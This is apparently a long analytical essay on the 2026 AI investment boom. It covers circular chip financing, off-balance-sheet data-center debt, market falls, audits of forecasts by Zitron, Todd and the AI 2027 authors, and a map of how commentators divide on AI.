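Suppliers have long financed their customers' purchases. Carmakers lend to drivers, and aircraft makers arrange loans for airlines. The practice has a bad reputation in technology because of the telecom boom. In 1998 Lucent, which made telephone equipment, agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a young company that was building a network. Lucent could record sales as Winstar spent the money. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001, when Lucent refused to lend any more, and Lucent lost both the customer and much of the money.

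Kress rejects the comparison with circular deals. She told investors that the labs' growth is limited by a shortage of computing power rather than customers, and that other buyers could use the same chips if a partner dropped out. Nvidia also promises some smaller cloud companies that it will pay for a minimum share of their capacity in return for part of their rental income. Kress said outside lenders still judge each of these projects on its merits, but their judgment is less reassuring because each project comes with Nvidia's promise to pay.

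The figures do support Nvidia on the scale of the problem. Nvidia spent $42.4 billion on shares in other companies in the six months to July 2026. Even if all that money had come back as chip orders, it would have made up less than a quarter of Nvidia's $177.8 billion revenue. About half the revenue came from hyperscalers, which don't need Nvidia's help to pay. In the following quarter, Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion, twice as much as a year earlier.

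Spending by the people and businesses that use the models is better evidence of final demand for AI than chip orders are, because a cloud company can buy chips in the hope of renting them out, as Winstar built a network in the hope of finding callers. Users are spending a lot at Anthropic, and computing was scarce in the autumn of 2026, whereas much of the fiber-optic cable of 2001 lay unused. Circular financing becomes dangerous if spending on the models stops growing, because the supplier then loses sales and the value of its investments at the same time.

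### From cash to debt

Hyperscalers used to hold far more cash than debt, but in 2026 they sold bonds on a huge scale, including a 100-year bond from Alphabet. The US Federal Reserve's November *Financial Stability Report*, as summarized by the Chinese business newspaper Yicai, found that AI-related debt sales had passed $680 billion by October, about five times the total for all of 2023. It also found that AI-related debt had risen from under 6 percent to about 31 percent of bond sales by financially strong companies outside finance.

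A growing part of the borrowing takes place outside the technology companies' own accounts. In a typical arrangement:

1. Investors set up a special-purpose company that exists only to own one data center.
2. The company borrows most of the construction cost by selling bonds or from private credit funds, which lend investors' money much as a bank lends deposits.
3. A technology company agrees to rent the building once it is finished, and sometimes guarantees part of its value.
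4. The rent repays the lenders.

The loan appears in the special-purpose company's accounts. The technology company has already promised to pay for the lease, but doesn't record it as a liability until the lease begins. In February the rating agency Moody's counted $662 billion of such future leases at five hyperscalers (Fortune, 2026). The Federal Reserve's later estimate of about $3 trillion also includes guarantees and other contracts, so the gap between the two figures does not measure growth. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* that these commitments have grown faster than the companies' debt.

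Companies keep these promises off their balance sheets but disclose many of them in the notes to their accounts. A company that keeps using its data centers is paying rent for something it uses, so not all of the $3 trillion is a likely loss. The leases become a problem in a slump, because a company can stop building but can't easily cancel a lease.

#### Oracle

Oracle is the most exposed of the large technology companies because it takes in much less cash than Amazon or Microsoft. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Oracle's contract with OpenAI runs for about five years, which works out at $60 billion a year, more than OpenAI's annualized revenue in November 2026. Oracle therefore depends on a customer that must either grow a great deal or keep raising money.

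Oracle planned to borrow at least $100 billion to build the data centers. At the end of 2025, the rating agency S&P rated Oracle's debt BBB, two steps above "junk", the grade for bonds with a substantial risk of default. Rating agencies downgraded Oracle's bonds in 2026, and banks marked down the value of its loans.

Investors can insure a company's debt with a credit default swap, which pays out if the company defaults. On October 8 the yearly price for Oracle reached a record 2.61 percent, so insuring $10 million of its debt for five years would have cost $261,000 a year. If lenders expect to lose 60 percent of their money in a default, the implied chance of default is roughly:

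2.61 / 0.60 = 4.35 percent a year, or about 20 percent over five years

The true chance is probably lower, since sellers of insurance want a profit and nervous lenders bid up the price. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in late October that AI investors and lenders were rushing to buy this insurance.

In September Oracle also tried to delay payments on a New Mexico data center by sending the developer a notice of force majeure, a claim that events beyond Oracle's control had kept it from meeting the contract. The developer belongs to Blue Owl, a private credit firm. If a tenant stops paying for a project like this, investors in the fund behind it bear the loss, even if they have never bought AI shares.

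CoreWeave, in which Nvidia owns shares, came under similar pressure in October. The strategist Dan Greenhaus told CNBC that he considered CoreWeave one of the riskiest bets on AI, and that rising interest rates would hurt such companies first. But *How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?* (Ma, 2026) lists several earlier scares, and share prices went on to new records after each one.

### The market falls of 2026

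South Korea had the year's most dramatic crash. Its main index, the KOSPI, lost 44 percent in 40 days in late June and July, erasing $2.18 trillion of market value. Two memory-chip makers, Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, had made up more than half of the index. News reports blamed big technology companies' poor short-term returns on AI and fears that demand for memory would slow.

The first part of that explanation is plausible, but the fear about memory was wrong, at least in the short run. In the same quarter, Nvidia raised its commitments to suppliers from $119 billion to $279 billion, mainly for memory and factory capacity. Part of the increase reflected higher memory prices, which don't suggest weak demand either.

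China's STAR 50, an index of technology companies listed in Shanghai, fell 40 percent from July to October. Reports cited export restrictions and limited demand, and several organizations said China's AI bubble had burst. That conclusion is less certain than the fall, because export restrictions are political and could hurt a sound company, and the index covers many businesses besides AI.

In November the S&P 500 entered a correction, usually defined as a fall of at least 10 percent from a recent high. The technology-heavy Nasdaq-100 came close to a bear market, a fall of 20 percent. Commentators attributed the declines to growing AI spending, the Democrats' gains in the midterm elections, and Huang's resignation from Nvidia after reports about his personal conduct. Nobody can say how much each contributed.

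Interest rates are at least as good an explanation. Ma reported in October that war in Iran and high oil prices had pushed bond yields to their highest level in more than 20 years, and that the Federal Reserve was raising rates again. Higher rates make distant AI profits worth less today, even if forecasts for AI haven't changed.

By early December the markets were calmer. Nvidia's board had reinstated Huang on November 23, though in late November its shares were still far below their peak. *The Wall Street Journal* warned that bond prices still showed signs of trouble. Anthropic's shares had fallen below their offer price within a week of the sale, but Forlini reported that they were about 45 percent above it on December 4.

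### What officials have warned of

Central banks and international bodies began to voice concern publicly in the autumn of 2025. In October, the Bank of England warned that the possible overvaluation of AI companies was increasing the risk of a worldwide fall in asset prices. Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), agreed and said a crash could slow global growth and hurt developing countries.

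In May 2026 the Financial Stability Board, which advises the G20 governments, warned that a sharp fall in asset prices could cause large losses in private credit, and that investors might rush to withdraw their money from private credit funds. Some funds already limit withdrawals, according to the Federal Reserve's November report. These limits protect a fund from having to sell its loans cheaply, but they can also alarm investors in other funds.

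The Federal Reserve was slower to single out AI. In autumn 2025, 30 percent of the market contacts it surveyed named AI as a possible shock, according to WICPA's *Fed survey* (2025). A year later, AI was the risk they named most often. In its November 2026 report, the Fed describes the circular deals and says technology companies may be much more exposed to a downturn than their balance sheets suggest.

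These are warnings about what could go wrong, and none gives a date. The same Federal Reserve report found that banks were sound, with capital near record levels, and that household debt was moderate.

### How losses would spread

Falling share prices would affect households first. Americans held about $51 trillion in shares and funds in 2025. A 20 percent fall would cost them roughly $10 trillion. If they cut their spending by three cents for each dollar lost, a common rule of thumb, the economy would lose about $300 billion of demand, or 1 percent of GDP.

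Companies would also build less. AI investment is about 3.6 percent of American GDP, so halving it would remove spending worth another 1.8 percent of GDP. But much of that money buys imported equipment, so countries such as South Korea and Taiwan would bear part of the loss.

The largest American banks have nearly $1 trillion of exposure to big technology firms, data center developers, private credit funds and utilities involved in AI financing, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). Most of that money would probably be safe in a crash, because the borrowers include some of the world's richest companies. But banks that lose money on weaker borrowers may lend less to everyone else, including businesses unrelated to AI. Hedge funds could make prices fall further, because their borrowing is at its highest since records began in 2013 and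 they may have to sell other assets to repay it.

The dot-com crash mostly hurt shareholders and led to only a mild recession. A crash now would involve more debt, which is the best reason to expect a worse recession. An HSBC economist said in November that little could prevent a global recession if the AI boom collapsed. But governments could cut interest rates or spend more, although high inflation would make both harder.

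### A crash because AI works

Most warnings assume that AI will disappoint. In February 2026 the research firm Citrini published a scenario, set in 2028, in which markets crash because AI succeeds:

1. AI becomes good enough to replace large numbers of well-paid office workers.
2. The workers who lose their jobs spend less, so companies' sales fall.
3. The companies cut costs by buying more AI and dismissing more people.
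4. Former high earners stop paying their mortgages, and the losses spread to banks and share prices.

Millions of people read the report, and the S&P 500 fell on the first trading day after it spread. IBM and the software company Datadog were among the stocks that fell, while the supermarket chain Kroger and the bleach maker Clorox rose. Investors seem to have sold shares in companies that AI might replace and bought shares in ones whose products people would still need.

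The scenario depends on the third step continuing unchecked. But if AI makes services much cheaper, their customers have money left to spend on other things. Governments can also support people who lose their jobs. The scenario also needs companies to replace staff much faster than they have so far. If it came true, it would be a disaster for bank shareholders and would prove the enthusiasts right about what AI can do.

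### What a crash would prove

Because prices can crash whether AI succeeds or fails, a crash is weak evidence about the technology. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80 percent chance that AI will prove very useful. They also expect a crash with 50 percent probability if it does and 70 percent if it doesn't. After a crash, their confidence should fall to:

(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 74 percent

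If there is no crash, it should rise to 87 percent. The probabilities are invented, but neither outcome justifies a large change of mind. A larger change would be justified only if a crash were much more likely when AI is useless than when it is useful, and the history of railways and the internet gives little reason to think that it is.

People would learn more from the cause of a crash than from its size. If customers stopped using AI because it didn't help them, that would support the skeptics whatever happened to share prices. If interest rates rose or a private credit fund collapsed while customers kept paying for more AI, the crash would mostly show that investors had borrowed too much. The cause of a rally matters too, because cheap credit can raise the price of a bad business. Anthropic's shares recovered in less than two weeks, too quickly for improvements in Claude to explain the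 rise.

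## Whose predictions have held up?

A market crash would be weak evidence about AI, but skeptics and enthusiasts have also made forecasts for specific dates, and many of those dates have passed. Each side tends to remember the other's failures. Well-known people have made so many confident statements about AI since 2022 that anyone can compile an embarrassing list for either side.

### How to score a forecast fairly

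A forecast can be tested only if it has a date, because otherwise its author can always say the time hasn't come yet. It also has to be specific enough for both sides to agree on whether it came true. Whoever scores a person's record should choose the forecasts without regard to how they turned out.

The exact wording of a forecast matters too. A Reddit user's list of Ed Zitron's failed predictions included one that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months. The programmer Dan Luu checked the original in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026) and found that Zitron had expected OpenAI either to collapse or to raise a lot more money. OpenAI raised the money, but Luu left the forecast out of his audit because it was almost bound to come true. OpenAI expected to lose money, and a company that loses money has to find more or close.

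Confidence should count as well. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which compares the probability someone gave with the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't):

score = (probability − outcome)²

A lower Brier score is better. If an event doesn't happen, someone who gave it a 60 percent chance scores 0.36, and someone who gave it 99 percent scores 0.98. A forecaster's overall score is the average, so a long run of safe predictions can hide a few confident mistakes. Pundits seldom give probabilities, so the scorer has to guess them from the pundit's language.

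### Benjamin Todd's review

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The forecasts came from Todd himself, AI researchers, the general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
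| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
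| Year AI solves an open mathematical problem such as a Millennium problem | About 2054 (researchers' median) | 2026 |

Each task's length is the time a skilled person would need to complete it. The Millennium problems are seven questions that each carry a $1 million prize.

The last row comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Todd scored the forecasts against a Millennium problem that OpenAI solved in September 2026, which made the researchers' median about 28 years too late. A computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven Millennium problems, followed four weeks after his review. Todd had given such a result a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027, for a Brier score of 0.86. He calls his estimate "woefully off", although events with a 7 percent chance happen about one time in 14.

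Todd thinks he went wrong partly because nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often predicted a pace between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low benchmark scores. On a steady exponential trend, a score takes as long to rise from 2 to 4 percent as from 10 to 20, so models can score near zero on a test shortly before they master it.

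He has a stake in his conclusion, because the review is partly a defense of an article he wrote in March 2025. In it he argued that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, by 2030, and readers accused him of falling for company hype. But he also reports where he may have been too optimistic. His median forecast for the frontier labs' annualized revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, and OpenAI and Anthropic together had only about $130 billion in the autumn.

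Most of the six rows in the table depend on how quickly the models improved. A forecaster who misjudged that speed would probably get nearly all of them wrong, so the rows are not six separate pieces of evidence.

Forecasts about the wider economy did much better. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and it hasn't had one. Skeptics such as Daron Acemoglu got this right, but so did many people who expect a boom later.

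#### Marcus and Schmidt

Todd names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few people who predicted the progress in mathematics. Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Marcus gave no probability, but the phrase suggests he thought the forecast was unlikely to come true, and on mathematics he was badly wrong.

Marcus's predictions about AI agents in 2025 held up better, since most of the agents disappointed their makers. But he also told Newport that the technology behind them would never deliver what the companies had promised. No amount of failure can confirm that forecast, though a success could refute it. Coding agents already count against the broadest version of his claim, but whether it holds for office work in general remains open.

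### Ed Zitron's record

Luu writes that he has no strong position for or against AI and owns shares in AI companies mainly through index funds, but his contempt for Zitron is obvious. To avoid picking only the failures, he had ChatGPT list Zitron's predictions, then read the linked posts himself and dropped any predictions that were too vague to score. He expects his audit to contain mistakes and has already corrected one, about which OpenAI model Zitron meant.

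Luu's most detailed example is a talk from November 2024. Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that Google and Microsoft no longer knew how to grow, so the industry was forcing AI into its products out of desperation. These are the companies' results for calendar years, with Google's under its parent, Alphabet:

| | Revenue, 2024 | Revenue, 2025 | Operating profit, 2024 | Operating profit, 2025 | Revenue growth, first half of 2026 |
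|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $165bn | $201bn | $69bn | $83bn | 30% |
| Alphabet | $350bn | $403bn | $112bn | $129bn | 23% |
| Microsoft | $262bn | $305bn | $118bn | $143bn | 18% |

The table doesn't show how fast the three companies would have grown without AI, which now brings Google and Microsoft a lot of cloud business. But all three were growing quickly when Zitron spoke. His evidence about Meta was an outside estimate that fewer people were using Facebook, while Meta's own figures showed use of its products rising.

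Other entries in the audit, two of which Tsai (2026) quotes in *Ed Zitron’s AI Predictions*, are easier to score:

- **Cursor.** Zitron said the coding company was dying and that even $10 billion was not a plausible sale price. It sold for $60 billion in 2026.
- **Gemini.** Google aimed for 500 million users by the end of 2025. Zitron called the number "so unrealistic that someone at Google should have been fired". Gemini had 750 million.
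- **Better models.** In 2024 Zitron argued that developers had reduced hallucinations about as far as they could, so AI was close to its limit. Models have improved enormously since.
- **The bubble.** Asked when it would pop, Zitron answered "No later than Q2 2026". Anthropic held its record share sale in November.

Zitron's wording implied near certainty that Google would miss its target for Gemini, and the result beat the target by half. The error would have been minor if he had only expressed cautious doubt. Luu says he has never been wrong about a prediction he made with anything close to that much confidence.

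The journalist Timothy B. Lee found a different kind of error in a spreadsheet Zitron used to estimate Anthropic's 2025 revenue. Zitron's total was $3.6 billion, while Anthropic had expected $4.7 billion, according to Understanding AI's *It still doesn’t look like there’s an AI bubble*. Zitron took the gap as a sign that something was wrong with the company's figures. But his spreadsheet omitted the first ten days of February, counted the first ten days of March twice, treated the two months from August 21 to October 21 as one, and skipped the rest of October. In all, it left out about six weeks of revenue, in the part of the year when Anthropic was earning most. Correcting these errors resolves the gap.

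Luu's audit covered only forecasts, so it leaves out Zitron's reporting, which has been much better than his predictions. His figures for Anthropic's cloud bills and OpenAI's 2025 accounts have both held up.

#### From a business case to allegations of fraud

*AI's biggest critic has lost the plot*, published by The Argument in April 2026, accuses Zitron of keeping his conclusion while replacing the reasons for it. In 2024 he quoted companies that admitted AI had done nothing for their revenue. He argued that the models would have to get much better to justify their cost, and that they were already "peaking". The Argument considers this case plausible for its time.

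By 2026 many more companies were paying for AI, and Zitron was comparing OpenAI to FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in a fraud. OpenAI had reported revenue of $2 billion a month. Zitron wrote that he had no proof but would bet that it was counting free usage as sales.

Later figures don't support him. OpenAI's revenue for the first quarter of 2026 averaged $1.9 billion a month, very close to what it had announced.

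Zitron made a more careful case against Anthropic in May, in *Anthropic's "Profitability" Swindle*. Anthropic's finance chief had told a court under oath that revenue exceeded $5 billion, but Zitron calculated that the company's published run rates implied $5.25 billion for January to March 2026 alone. He concluded that nobody could reconcile the numbers. The October prospectus implies that revenue for those three months was about $4.7 billion, so Zitron's total was about 12 percent too high. The gap shows that run rates can overstate revenue, but it is not evidence that Anthropic invented its sales. *The Wall Street Journal* had reported in May that Anthropic expected an operating profit of $559 million for the second quarter. The actual figure was $974 million, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic's first profitable quarter came with a $66.3bn net loss*.

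The Argument goes too far when it calls the new emphasis "basically an admission" that the economic case had failed, since the labs' losses in 2025 support that case. The essay is more convincing about a contradiction in his work. He says companies are building too many data centers, and also that many of the planned ones are late or cancelled. He counts both against the industry, although the delays would reduce the overbuilding.

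The essay also says that coding alone probably couldn't pay for all the planned construction if models stopped improving, and that OpenAI and Anthropic could both fail.

#### How Zitron answers

Zitron has addressed his record several times. When *Vanity Fair* asked about his wrong predictions since 2024, he said he had learned a lot in those two years (Heer, 2026, *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron’s Predictions Been?*). In the same interview, he estimated that without the financial excess, language models were probably a $30 billion-a-year industry. Anthropic alone took in more than that in the first nine months of 2026, though Zitron could answer that much of its revenue is part of the excess.

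Zitron has conceded very little about the models. In an interview for IT Brew's *Ed Zitron on AI bubbles, government subsidies, and more*, he said their abilities were "basically the same" as a year earlier, though they might be better at coding. He dismisses benchmarks because companies train their models to do well on them. That worry is reasonable, but it doesn't explain how a model could help prove theorems that nobody had proved before.

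Luu quotes Zitron as saying that it "isn't super useful to attach things to time", although he stood by his prediction. He now prefers to describe what the end of the bubble would look like. In *AI Bubble 2027*, Zitron expects it to end through a series of events that could take more than a year, and cites a venture capitalist's estimate that funding will run out around February 2027. A gradual collapse is plausible, since the housing bubble of the 2000s ended that way, but predicting one makes the forecast harder to score, because almost any bad month for technology shares could count as one of the events.

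Zitron gave his fullest answer on November 20, in *Premium: Bursting Bubbles* (Zitron, 2026). He complains that people who call a bubble early are told that "being early is the same thing as being wrong", while the boom's promoters never explain who will win, how or when. He agrees that language models have become a dangerous tool for criminals, but says this does not disprove any of his larger thesis that companies have overstated AI's abilities and returns. He writes that the bubble has yet to burst but is clearly on its way.

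His complaint that promoters are vague is fair to many investors and commentators, but less fair to the heads of AI companies, several of whom gave dates.

### Forecasts by enthusiasts

The website AI Forecast Ledger records well-known predictions about AI and explains how it will grade each one. Its scorecard, *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), shows that by September 2026 it had settled five of the 11 predictions it tracks and judged only one correct. That prediction, on which the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had a bet with the researcher Paul Christiano, was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Google DeepMind's system reached the gold standard that year, with 35 points out of 42.

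The four misses are instructive, but one success in five is a poor estimate of how accurate enthusiasts are in general. The site deliberately collects the "loudest" predictions, and bold claims get more attention than careful ones.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The number of American radiologists rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and there is still a shortage. AI Forecast Ledger grades Hinton on the number of radiologists, which he did not strictly predict. But his advice assumed that hospitals would need fewer of them, and following it would have made the shortage worse. Hinton has admitted that he was wrong, according to *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026).

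Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. There is no agreed test for this, so it was a poor forecast regardless of the outcome. On any ordinary reading it was also wrong, because months after the deadline the leading models still failed at ARC-AGI-3 games that untrained people could solve.

**Sam Altman on agents.** Altman predicted only that "we may see" the first agents join the workforce in 2025, which is almost impossible to refute. His colleague Kevin Weil more definitely predicted that ChatGPT would start doing real-world tasks that year, such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms. Outside programming, agents mostly could not do this reliably. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) notes that large companies were still struggling in August 2026, when a report described Meta's abandoned plan to cut some teams by 60 percent and rely on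 agents.

Dario Amodei expected AI to be writing 90 percent of code by 2025. Whether he was right depends on whose code is counted, because a frontier lab can pass 90 percent long before a bank or a hospital does. For the industry as a whole, the forecast was clearly too early, as Daniotti and colleagues' much lower estimate for Python code suggests.

### "AI 2027"

The *AI 2027* scenario is unusually easy to check because it contains many dated numbers. Two of its writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), checked it in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. They gave each prediction a speed, where 100 percent means that reality kept pace with the scenario. In February 2026 they put the overall pace of the measurable predictions at about 65 percent, and in July they raised the estimate to about 75 percent. At that speed, a year of progress in the scenario takes 16 months in reality.

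The exact figure depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped similar predictions, which gave 58 to 66 percent in February. Counting every prediction separately gave a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. They were grading their own predictions and, to their credit, preferred the lower result.

*AI 2027* underestimated AI revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $65 billion. Todd considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts he reviewed.

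The scenario's predictions that have held up so far, however, were the easier ones. Other people who expected rapid progress could have predicted much of what it says about 2025 and 2026. Its distinctive claim is that in 2027 AI will take over AI research and, within months, reach superintelligence. At 65 percent of the predicted pace, that stage would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029, and Lifland and Kokotajlo expect slower growth in computing and staff to delay it further. Their good record so far is some reason to take the claim seriously, but the claim itself has not yet been tested.

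### Wrong direction or wrong date?

Todd thinks company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, while AI Forecast Ledger gives failing grades to nearly all the enthusiasts it has assessed. They disagree partly because AI Forecast Ledger grades predictions on whether they had come true by the deadline, and Todd gives credit for being close. He suggests that when company leaders said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months.

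Getting the date wrong is a smaller error than getting the direction wrong, because the forecaster has still identified what is changing. Amodei's date for code was too early and the dates given for mathematics by researchers in the 2024 survey were too late, but the changes they expected did come. Hinton was wrong about the direction, because demand for radiologists rose. Zitron was also wrong about the direction when he said that Meta was dying and that models had stopped improving.

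For anyone who has to act on a forecast, getting the date right can still matter more than getting the direction right. A company that dismissed its staff in early 2025 because it expected agents to replace them soon would have been in serious trouble by the summer. An investor who sold everything in March 2024, when Zitron first asked whether AI had peaked, would have missed most of the boom.

"Early, not wrong" is therefore a reasonable defense only if it has a time limit, which should be the same for both sides. Todd allows company leaders up to three times as long as they promised. By November 2025, Zitron had given the bubble until mid-2026, so the same allowance would give him until at least the summer of 2027. If AI companies are still raising money easily and customers are still buying more then, he will have been wrong about the bubble by the standard that excuses Altman and Amodei.

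## How do public intellectuals divide, and why?

People may want the same AI law while agreeing about almost nothing else, or expect the same crash while holding opposite views of the technology. The labels "skeptic" and "enthusiast" hide most of these differences, so several writers have looked for a better way to group people.

Thompson writes in his May 2026 essay that the most urgent policy disputes are really about whether AI is normal in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. Some people expect it to follow the pattern of railroads and electricity, while others expect it to improve itself until no precedent applies. This explains why Narayanan and Kokotajlo can look at the same model and plan for very different futures. But Thompson's list of what is normal for a new technology includes bubbles, monopolies, lost jobs and an early period of "safety chaos". Someone can therefore agree that AI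 is normal and still expect a crash or want to break up AI companies.

### STABL's chart

Narayanan and Kapoor's new research group, STABL, asks two questions instead of one. The vertical axis of its chart shows how seriously someone takes AI's potential to transform society. The horizontal axis shows how seriously they take the bottlenecks between a capable model and its effects, such as regulation, professional norms and slow-moving organizations. Kapoor and colleagues name almost nobody, but many well-known commentators have said enough to suggest a place:

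| | Bottlenecks matter little | Bottlenecks matter a lot |
|---|---|---|
| AI's potential is very large | Dwarkesh Patel, Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano | Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor, Andrej Karpathy |
| AI's potential is limited | Ed Zitron, Emily Bender, Alex Hanna | Daron Acemoglu, Audrey Watters |

STABL calls the top-left view technological determinism, the belief that superintelligence will overcome the obstacles. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate published by Patel (2026), Kokotajlo said AI research would probably be fully automatic in 2027, after which the limits of current systems would "melt away relatively quickly". Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, sees a one-in-three chance of an AI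 that could overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down, according to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*. Kapoor and colleagues point out that this corner therefore includes some of the industry's fiercest critics as well as its chief executives.

STABL puts itself in the **top right**. Timothy B. Lee, who writes Understanding AI, took a similar position in 2025, when he called AI's potential immense but thought it could take decades to unlock. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* makes the same case for investing heavily in institutions.

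In the **bottom right**, Kapoor and colleagues place people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want technology to fit around them. They cite bans on legal advice from AI and resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. Watters fits this description fairly well. Acemoglu fits it less well, because he wants developers to build different tools and isn't particularly attached to how offices work now.

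Kapoor and colleagues don't discuss the **bottom-left** corner, but it suits anyone who thinks the products barely work and so has little need for a theory about what slows them down. In Bateman and Zitron's *AI's Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble* (2025), Zitron said of the models, "What we're seeing today is pretty much what they're always gonna be like." The economist Servaas Storm is near this corner. In *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on 'Scaling' AI* (2025), he says that making models ever larger "must fail" as a route to superintelligence and that the bubble will pop.

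### What the chart leaves out

Cory Doctorow is hard to place because his main question is who gains. In Jacobin's *Is There Life After AI?* (2026), he argues that investors love current AI because it lets them replace expertise with money. Builders of earlier systems had to understand a problem, such as the rules of chess, before a computer could work on it. Developers now gather enormous amounts of data and pay for enough computing to find patterns in it. In his view, people with money usually lack expertise, and they no longer have to win over the few people who have it.

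The argument doesn't depend on how large AI's potential is, although the Riemann proof counts against its strongest version, since Claude needed a mathematician to guide it. The Marxist economist Michael Roberts goes further. In *Just one big trade*, Roberts (2026) writes that if AI succeeds for the owners of capital, it will do so at the expense of the working class. He could appear on the chart next to an investor who hopes for that success.

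The chart also has no axis for financial risk. Grace Blakeley, a left-wing writer on economics, says in *Data centres and democracy* that AI is "absolutely in a bubble" but may still change the economy permanently. That could put her in the top half with Karpathy, even though he told Patel he saw no clear sign of overbuilding. American Affairs' *Understanding the LLM Bubble* (2026) accepts that language models have value and asks only whether that value justifies trillions of dollars of investment.

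The horizontal axis also combines what people expect with what they want. One person may take bottlenecks seriously because they expect hospitals to change slowly. Another may think the existing bottlenecks are too weak and want to create a new one, as Hollywood's screenwriters did when they went on strike in 2023. These two people would make opposite predictions about what happens if nobody acts.

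### The argument on the left

In February 2026, Dan Kagan-Kans started a long argument among left-wing writers with *The left is missing out on AI*, published in Transformer. He quoted *The Nation*, *The New Republic*, *The New York Review of Books* and *n+1* describing language models as machines that merely predict or rearrange words. Kagan-Kans compared this to an old argument against worrying about climate change, that carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04 percent of the atmosphere. The figure is right, but it doesn't show how much heat the gas traps, just as the fact that a model predicts the next word doesn't show how much it can do.

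He also found it odd that critics say both that bosses will replace workers with AI and that AI can't do the work. This point is weaker, because employers can replace workers in the mistaken belief that AI can do their jobs, which is what Doctorow fears.

The journalist Brian Merchant replied in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*. He pointed to polls in which Americans are more worried than enthusiastic about AI, successful campaigns against data centers, and popular proposals in New York, Colorado and California to regulate AI. He credited much of this to unions, environmental groups and artists on the left.

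Catherine Bracy, in *The Critics are Right*, mostly sided with Kagan-Kans, although her organization, TechEquity, leads a coalition of more than 40 left-leaning groups in California. She thinks the AI industry's behavior caused much of the public hostility. She complains that the left talks about corporate power and governance while the right talks about children, relationships and what it means to be human.

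Kagan-Kans and Merchant can both be right, because Kagan-Kans is judging what left-wing intellectuals believe about the technology, while Merchant is judging how well the left is doing politically. The votes on data centers in November support Merchant. In the fall of 2025, *n+1* predicted that AI's progress would stall, and three much better models appeared weeks later. That supports Kagan-Kans, as do the year's mathematical results.

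The socialist magazine *Jacobin* has published several sides of the argument. In *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), Leigh Phillips criticized leftists who dismiss warnings of catastrophe as criti-hype. The author Richard Seymour, for example, had called AI risk "100 percent bullshit". Phillips answered that in the story of the boy who cried wolf, there really was a wolf. A month later, in *Wall Street Is Getting Very Nervous About AI* (2026), Branko Marcetic wrote that the industry increasingly seemed to rest on "artificially inflated hopes and bad accounting". The two articles are compatible, since a badly financed company can still build something dangerous.

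The quarrel predates this exchange and continues. *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism* made the same complaint in 2024, that the left was giving up its chance to shape the technology. In July, the media scholar Olivier Jutel replied to such criticism in *Left-Bashing in the AI Bubble* (Jutel, 2026), which describes the industry as "a monstrous waste of money and resources".

The left also has a tradition of welcoming automation. AlgorithmWatch's *Why left-wing parties are not pushing for GenAI* asked Alex Williams, a writer in that tradition, whether generative AI was what he had hoped for. Williams answered that his version would require public control of the technology, presumably through the state.

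### Divided professions

Economists disagree about how capable AI will become as well as about its economic effects. Storm assumes that the technology will fall short. Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, whom Patel interviewed in June, took AGI as their starting point and discussed how to tax and share the wealth. These economists would have to settle the technical question before they could argue about the economics.

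Others disagree mainly about what capable AI does to an economy, which Karger and colleagues found to be the larger source of disagreement among experts. Acemoglu expects little effect, while Erik Brynjolfsson expects a much larger one once firms have reorganized. Paul Krugman wrote in the *New York Times* in March 2023 that AI might change everything, but probably not quickly. Tyler Cowen combined the two halves of STABL's view most starkly. In 2025 he said that OpenAI's o3 was already AGI, yet he expected AI to add only about half a percentage point to annual economic growth.

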